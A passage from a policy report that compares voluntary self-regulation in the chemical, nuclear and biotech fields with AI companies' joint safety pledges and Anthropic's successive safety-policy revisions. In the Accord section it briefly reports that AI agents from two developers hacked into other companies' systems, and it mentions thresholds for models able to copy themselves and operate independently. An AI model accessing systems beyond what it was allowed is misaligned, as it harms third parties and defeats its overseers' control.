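In 2002 the association announced an overhaul. An early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that government rules had come to cover most of the programme's activities (75% by 2002, up from 13% in 1988). Critics had also complained that nobody checked the members. The association replaced the codes with a management system, and from 2005 independent auditors had to certify every member's system.

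This should have been a good test of whether outside inspection can make a weak voluntary rule effective. The published version of the study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. A likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had procedures for setting and reviewing goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Outside evaluators of AI developers could have the same problem if they confirm only that a company has a testing process.

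The programme did help protect companies' share prices from accidents at other firms. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards the loss was negligible. Barnett and King found no sign that this change was explained by memories of Bhopal fading over time.

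The programme protected companies by reducing the damage that an accident at a member firm did to other firms' share prices, and non-members benefited as much as members did. Barnett and King think the main reason was communication. Companies reassured people by opening their plants to visitors and helping one another respond quickly after an accident. Together with the emissions studies, this means a voluntary programme can relieve an industry of much of the pressure that led it to create the programme, without making its members much cleaner. The programme can then survive for decades because it is useful to the companies, even if it does little of what the public wanted.

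### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In October the presidential commission that investigated the accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter government regulation. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its founding chairman said the accident showed that each company with a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee". The title of the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, echoes his remark.

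The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, described how INPO works when it considered whether the oil industry should copy the nuclear one. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants to treat ticking boxes as the goal.

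INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it immediately. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.

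Michael Morris, who ran a utility with one nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his reactors but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The meetings probably explain some of this, although a chief executive has good reasons to watch a reactor closely even without them.

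The public never saw the grades, and a utility could not easily have learned other plants' grades without belonging to INPO. Keohane thought this kind of members-only information made regimes valuable, and AI developers can't get it from one another's published policies.

A bad grade also cost money. The utilities insured their own sites against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff could look at INPO's ratings and which charged well-rated sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to tell the insurer and show how it would replace INPO's oversight, and the insurer's board would probably have discussed cancelling its cover. No utility ever tried to leave. Free riding was therefore much harder than in the chemical industry, where a company could neglect the codes and keep its membership.

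INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a reactor. INPO normally kept its assessments from the public, but it told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In late 1984 its inspectors began reporting safety problems at the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, and INPO's concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts assembled by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The Oil Spill Commission considers this the moment when other utilities learned how much power INPO had, nine years after they founded it.

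Nuclear plants have become safer by several measures since then. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the commission reports a sixfold improvement in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. INPO has still lasted. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes a section INPO wrote. In January 2026 an INPO leader told the American Nuclear Society, in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the institute's mission was still to promote excellence in safety and reliability.

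Students in the punishment experiment kept cooperating once they could fine one another, and what happened in the two industries fits that result fairly well. But the comparison involves only two programmes, which differed in many ways besides their penalties.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. At a conference in 1973, scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and in July 1974 a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA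 from animal tumour viruses into bacteria.

No scientist is known to have broken the pause, although no inspectors enforced it. Secret experiments had little value to academics, who get credit for their work by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the violation. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and their members mostly knew one another. Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the first suitable carriers for foreign DNA, asked laboratories that wanted it to agree not to use it for the riskiest work. Violators would also have faced disapproval from the people who reviewed their papers and grant applications.

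The Berg letter also asked for only a short wait. The international meeting it called for took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. Waiting a few months was a fairly small sacrifice compared with a ruined reputation. A known end date can make cooperation break down early, but the scientists expected another rule to follow, so anyone who cheated in the last month would still have had to deal with the same colleagues afterwards.

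About 150 people, including lawyers and journalists, attended the Asilomar conference. They recommended that most experiments resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

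The NIH guidelines served the same purpose as the pause they replaced, and they have lasted about fifty years with many revisions. They were harder to write than a letter but much easier to follow than a ban, because scientists could do most experiments if they took the right precautions. They were also tied to NIH funding. Universities had to set up committees to review experiments, and a violation could put grants at risk. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the approvals he needed. He lost research grants and his position as head of his division.

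The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as scientists gained experience and found less danger than they had feared. This new evidence was a good reason to loosen the rules, though in other cases loosening can be a sign that a rule's supporters have given up on it. The scientists who wanted looser rules also had an interest in concluding that the danger was small, so it helped that a public agency made the decision and published its reasons.

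This case suggests that a short pause may be most useful for gaining time to write a rule that people can follow for longer. The pause worked partly because the scientists had agreed in advance to meet and discuss what should come next, and because a funder was ready to adopt the result. A company that pauses without either arrangement may resume where it stopped.

### The threat of legislation

All three groups had reason to fear stricter laws if they did nothing. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite regulators in Japan and Europe who threaten stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes.

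In 1998 the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this kind of bargaining between a regulator and a polluter. The two can agree on a voluntary clean-up, and if they fail, a legislature may impose one. The polluter will agree only if the voluntary clean-up costs no more than the law would cost, multiplied by the chance that the law passes. If the threat of legislation is weak, the agreement will be too, unless the regulator also offers an incentive such as a subsidy.

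In 2000 John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled an industry that restrains itself before a law is passed. Citizens have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law, so companies can restrain themselves just enough that lobbying no longer seems worthwhile. They tested this on American data, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of legislation, and found that a greater threat led companies to reduce toxic releases. People who join such groups may also put pressure on companies in other ways, so the data don't isolate the effect of that threat.

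Companies that adopt a voluntary code to prevent a law should drop or loosen it when the law becomes less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cost each of ten companies $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing if the industry does nothing. Each company expects to lose $50 million, so all ten would be better off with a code that costs each of them $30 million and removes the threat of the law. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, the expected loss falls to $10 million, which is less than the code costs. The companies would probably then drop the code or loosen it until it cost each of them less than $10 million.

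Past spending could keep the code in place for a while. If the companies have already spent $22 million of the $30 million on equipment that is now installed, keeping the code costs only another $8 million, which is still less than $10 million. Keohane attributed this advantage to existing regimes.

Even a strong threat of a new law may not be enough, because the law would apply to the whole industry. If each company's compliance lowers the chance of a law by 5 percentage points, a company that ignores the code saves $30 million and adds only $5 million to its own expected loss. Every company then prefers to let the others comply. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) likewise attributes free riding to the fact that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. The NRC solved this problem for INPO because it could shut one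 badly run plant and leave the others alone, but the chemical industry's association had nothing comparable.

A legislature also weakens its threat to regulate when it drops a bill in return for a promise from companies. Reviving the bill may take years, and the companies know this. A voluntary rule should therefore last longer when a regulator can already act, as the NRC could, than when supporters of a law would first have to win a new majority.

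The Oil Spill Commission describes two voluntary schemes that did badly after regulators stepped back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Firms such as Bear Stearns underestimated their exposure to falling house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. The Oil Spill Commission chose these cases as warnings, so they can't show how often voluntary schemes fail without a regulator.

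Responsible Care fits the prediction less well. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, found it remarkable that a programme that may have begun to head off regulation later added mandatory audits. If the threat of regulation after Bhopal had been the programme's only support, its rules should have loosened by 2002. But the attacks of September 2001 had made chemical plants look like targets and renewed the prospect of legislation. Terry Yosie, the association's vice president, pointed out to the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the 2002 changes included a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Early studies showing the programme's weak results had also embarrassed the association.

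### How far these cases apply to AI

Rivalry among the firms is the most obvious difference. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly and charged prices that state regulators approved, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn commercially valuable information. The Oil Spill Commission expected the same difficulty in the oil industry, where companies also worried that joint safety work might expose them to antitrust claims.

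INPO's later history makes this difference a little less discouraging. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and owners of nuclear plants began to compete on price. INPO survived, perhaps because by then it had trained inspectors, a link to insurance and a record that its members trusted. Nobody can know whether competing utilities would have founded it, but it seems to have outlasted some of the conditions that made it easy to create, as Keohane would expect.

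AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. An inspection every two years suits a reactor that will run for decades on a familiar design, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times between inspections. The voluntary programmes also took a long time to become effective. Responsible Care required outside certification 16 years after American companies ratified it, and INPO needed nine years to show that it could force out a utility's management. The biologists were fastest, taking 23 months from the Berg letter to the NIH guidelines. Even in that time, an AI safety rule could become outdated before it took effect, unless it applied to whatever model was newest.

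The survival of voluntary safety rules may depend most on whether one company's accident harms all the others. After Three Mile Island, every utility with a reactor had reason to care how the others ran theirs. An AI accident could have the same effect if it made people afraid of the technology or led to strict laws for every developer. But if customers blamed only the company responsible, they could switch to a rival the same day, and the rival would gain. Developers that expected this would have little reason to pay for one another's safety. They might even prefer that a competitor's weaknesses go unfixed until there was a scandal, unless they feared an accident serious enough to hurt blameless companies too.

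## Joint pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies signed three joint pledges between 2023 and 2026: the White House voluntary commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies that signed have faced far less pressure than INPO put on nuclear utilities.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
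|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| **Signatories** | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| **Main duties** | Eight, from testing models to watermarking | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| **Deadline** | None | Paris summit, February 2025 | None in the text; target dates followed in December 2026 |
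| **Checking** | Companies report on their new models | Companies report on their own compliance | An auditor that each company chooses |
| **End** | When regulation covers the same issues | No date | No date |

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight duties:

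1. Have staff and outsiders try to make new models misbehave, which the industry calls red-teaming.
2. Share information about dangers with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-made sound and images, for example with watermarks.
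6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. Taken literally, this let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, which closed most of the gap.

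The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the 16 original signatories had already signed the White House pledge. The newcomers included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by that summit. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. None of the eight duties from 2023 had required a company to hold back a model.

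The Seoul signatories also affirmed all eight of the 2023 commitments, in almost the same words, so the Seoul pledge helped to maintain the earlier one. It also gave those commitments two sponsors other than the US government, which mattered after the American election.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord in September 2026, and all six had already signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign.

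The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text. Besides the controls, audits and board oversight described earlier, the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Their controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

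### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, drawn from the wording of the pledge's eight duties. The duty to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

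Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which required 480 judgements. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached a consensus. The pledge's vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For instance, it is hard to decide whether a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers didn't use leaks, press reports or outside analyses. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would therefore have scored the same as one that ignored it, even though most of the duties did not require companies to publish anything.

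OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Keohane would call this harmony, since the companies would probably have done it without a pledge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

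Self-interest doesn't explain every score. The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero, even though companies benefit from these reports and have good reason to advertise any reward they offer.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The two extra months can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledge fitted the first group's existing business better. Six of the seven July signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The gap may therefore have more to do with being a large developer than with signing early.

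The pledge to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. But a company's silence is weaker evidence of failure here than for any other pledge, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

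Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of these received full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. This helped raise the watermarking average to 92%, compared with 84% among the eight companies that did make such models. The overall average of 53% is therefore a rough guide to how much companies disclosed, and a rougher one to how well they kept their promises.

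A year after the first companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked all seven what they had done, and six replied. Their answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on public reporting and on rewards for outsiders. These findings are broadly consistent with the later scores, although they rest on the companies' own brief replies.

Neither exercise can show that the pledge changed how companies behaved. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed and had no comparison group of non-signatories. They also scored each company only once, so their results can't show whether compliance was improving or declining.

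### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. By December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit, METR had counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

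*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that the problem was not specific to China. France's own signatory, Mistral, also missed the deadline, even though France hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

The Seoul pledge's deadline probably had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, so it cannot have prompted those.

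*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The Seoul pledge never required companies to match the nuclear industry, so these scores do not measure compliance with the pledge. A young industry would naturally score poorly against the nuclear industry's standard. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could have promised much more by using practices already in other companies' frameworks.

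Some of the detailed findings bear on the Seoul pledge, whose signatories agreed that people should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" about important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its commitment.

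The promise to hold back a dangerous model has also weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The Seoul pledge covers all four companies.

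The joint text hasn't changed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one update, the addition of new signatories in 2025. But the companies agreed that their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" might evolve if they publicly explained why. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, so a developer could argue that it is allowed to revise even this promise. If so, the most demanding part of the pledge can remain in the text indefinitely because no company has to keep it in its original form.

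On this generous reading, companies would still have to give their reasons for weakening a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, which looks like a breach of the Seoul pledge.

### When the sponsors changed

In November 2024, after Trump won the presidential election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories of the White House pledge whether they would keep it. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* gives their answers:

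| Answer | Companies |
|---|---|
| Reaffirmed the pledge | Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| Replied without clearly reaffirming it | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Declined to comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No reply published | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

These answers are a poor guide to what the companies were doing. In the study by Wang and colleagues, all three companies that reaffirmed the pledge scored below average: Inflection and Scale AI each scored 37%, and Nvidia scored 50%. Anthropic and Microsoft, neither of which reaffirmed it, scored 80% and 73% and were among the top four. Reaffirming the pledge took one email, and a company that had already done much of what it promised may have seen little to gain from publicly endorsing Biden's policy just before Trump took office.

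Inflection also missed the Seoul deadline, three months after it reaffirmed the White House pledge. Microsoft had hired Inflection's leaders and most of its staff in early 2024, so the missed deadline may not have been a sign of bad faith. A pledge can outlast a signatory's ability or willingness to keep it.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but his administration did not formally cancel the companies' commitments. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that compliance would become a lower priority, but Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the commitments covered. The scores don't test either prediction, because their evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office.

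It is unclear whether the White House pledge is still in force. The companies said they intended to keep it until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", but did not specify which country's regulations would count or how many of the eight duties those regulations had to cover. The European Union and California have since passed laws that refer to safety frameworks. A company could argue that these laws have ended the pledge, though a critic could reply that they cover too few of its duties to do so.

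The Seoul pledge also lost a sponsor when Britain's Conservative government, which had helped arrange it, was voted out six weeks later. The new Labour government kept the list of signatories open and added four companies the following February. A new government can therefore continue to maintain a pledge it inherited. However, Labour was less successful at maintaining compliance than membership, as only two of the four new signatories, Nvidia and Magic, had published a framework by December 2025.

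### Whether the Accord continues the old pledge

The next table compares the eight duties of 2023 with the Accord. "Dropped" means the Accord contains no equivalent duty. Companies that signed both have not necessarily renounced the earlier promise.

| Subject | Change from 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing by staff and outsiders | Kept in part: companies monitor their models, and an outsider assesses the controls |
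| Sharing information | Kept in part: companies meet to discuss standards, but don't promise to tell governments about dangers |
| Protecting model weights | Dropped |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Dropped |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | Dropped |
| Public reports on new models | Dropped: the required reports go to a board committee |
| Research on societal risks | Dropped |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | Dropped |
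| Controls during training | Added |
| Internal team to check the controls | Added |
| Independent board committee | Added |
| Duty to fix the problems found | Added |

The Accord has no equivalent for six of the eight duties and keeps only part of the other two. The biggest addition requires companies to monitor models during training. In 2023 they promised a detailed red-teaming programme only for major public releases, which could leave models used internally largely uncovered.

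Companies have also changed whom they promise to inform. In 2023 they said they would publish their test results and their models' limitations. Under the Accord, each company's auditors and internal teams report to its board. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 pledge because companies had published a good deal about what they were doing. A similar study of the Accord might have very little to score, unless companies publish their audits voluntarily or continue the public reporting they promised at Seoul.

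The Accord is therefore better described as replacing the 2023 pledge than as continuing it. Nobody has announced that the old pledge has lapsed, but the White House now asks companies about their controls and auditors under the Accord, which leaves out most of what the White House asked them for in 2023. Eleven of the 2023 signatories did not sign the Accord. Five of them, Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Microsoft, are in the Seoul pledge. The other six, including Apple and Palantir, are in neither, so neither later pledge took over their old duties.

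The Seoul commitments listed eight older duties in one sentence. That sentence would have fitted on the Accord's single page, so the companies could have made new promises without leaving out the old ones. The omission probably had more to do with the priorities of the companies and the new administration than with the difficulty of writing a longer text.

### Two readings of its worth

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* gives a favourable assessment of the commitment. An outside auditor may discover weak controls before they cause harm, and the companies can change their methods as the technology changes. If an accident happens, the audit may help courts distinguish recklessness from an unforeseen danger. The article also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise.

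*Trump's AI Accord*, a lawyer's analysis in the National Law Review, finds the outside audits the most interesting part, since people other than a company's managers would also judge whether its controls work. But the Accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The possible role of the Federal Trade Commission is also less of an improvement over the White House and Seoul pledges than it seems, because those were public promises too.

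On a sceptical reading, the Accord asks for little that its signatories were not already doing. All six already had safety policies with provisions on oversight. Business Standard notes that AI developers already tested their own models and published safety assessments. The 2023 pledge drew the same criticism. FedScoop observed that companies would probably have worked on many of the pledge's subjects anyway, and Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America said the promises were not "game-changing".

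This criticism is stronger for some signatories than for others. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors. Six of the 12 later signed the Accord, so at least one signatory had scored zero. The same study found that independent oversight was largely absent across the industry, although Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in some detail. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for safety and Anthropic a C+. A company such as xAI would probably have to change more than Anthropic to comply with the Accord.

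A more serious weakness is that the Accord does not specify how good the controls must be. The auditor has to assess whether they are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are meant to operate. The company also chooses the auditor, and the Accord sets no common method of testing. As in Responsible Care, a company with weak controls could pass its audit if they worked as designed.

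The regular meetings may eventually solve this if the companies use them to agree on minimum standards. Six companies may find that easier than twenty would, and others could join later. But the companies that decide how demanding the standards are will also have to follow them.

### The first dates

The administration followed up its pledge within ten weeks. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who would report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to implement the Accord. xAI's place in the White House's list of companies went to SpaceX. The broadcaster CNA reported the target dates:

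| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates remove one of the 2023 pledge's main weaknesses, which was that nobody had arranged to monitor companies after they signed. By meeting the companies and setting dates, the administration did some of what is needed to maintain a commitment. In January it can ask each company for details such as the name of its auditor, but the Accord still provides no penalty for a company without an answer.

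Some of the Accord's pledges are worded more firmly than others. According to the White House, the signatories "committed" to having minimum standards in place but "will aim" to have their board committees meet. As of early December 2026, none of the dates had arrived, so it was too early to check even whether the signatories had met them.

The timetable also limits what the first reviews can show. Companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board committees could meet on the day those standards take effect. A committee meeting that day could confirm that its company had a team, an auditor and a set of rules, but it would have almost no evidence of whether the rules were working.

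## How AI developers have revised their own safety policies

Joint pledges leave most details to each company's own safety policy, so successive versions of these policies are the best record of what each developer has promised and how long the promises have lasted.

### From threshold to delay

In a safety policy, a developer normally names a capability that would make a model dangerous, lists the safeguards such a model would need, and promises to hold the model back if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would assess what a model could do, then assess its safeguards, and then either continue or restrict deployment and further scaling.

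A model reached Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make such a weapon. The model then needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had to withhold the model until these safeguards were ready.

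In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached this threshold, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and released the model with them. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to act on its promise to delay.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Anthropic first rewrote its policy in October 2024. It made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. But if a model could copy itself and operate independently, the new version required more tests instead of the stronger safeguards in the original.

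Anthropic also acknowledged that, under the first version of its policy, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought a three-month schedule led to rushed work. That may well be true, and outsiders would probably not have known about the delay if Anthropic hadn't told them. But when a company loosens a rule after breaking it, others can't easily tell whether the rule was badly designed or merely inconvenient.

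In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels undefined but promised to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. The March 2025 revision dropped that deadline while the scheme was still unfinished, a change that received less attention than it deserved. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote about who those safeguards had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. In its changelog, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the company's safeguards. This argument is reasonable,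 but Anthropic had an obvious interest in lowering a standard it would soon have to meet.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but this promise had always come with an escape clause. GovAI explains that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

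Anthropic's earlier safety policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could reduce if rivals were careless. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, starts from a lower level and promises more only if rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It had expected to need protection against theft by the most capable governments for more advanced models, but the new version makes this a recommendation for the whole industry.

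In the current version, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. The first, described in the earlier discussion of hard cases, applies when Anthropic has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay its own models until it matched those competitors. The third is to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, though Anthropic would not necessarily delay anything to do so.

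These promises do not cover the situation where a promise would matter most. Suppose Anthropic and two other developers are about level, and one of the others has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no significant lead and not every competitor is careful.

Both promises to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if models normally improve as much in a year as they would from nine times the computing power, they would have to improve as much as they would from 81 times (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not qualify on the second condition if AI tools were greatly speeding up research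 but other factors were slowing it down by as much.

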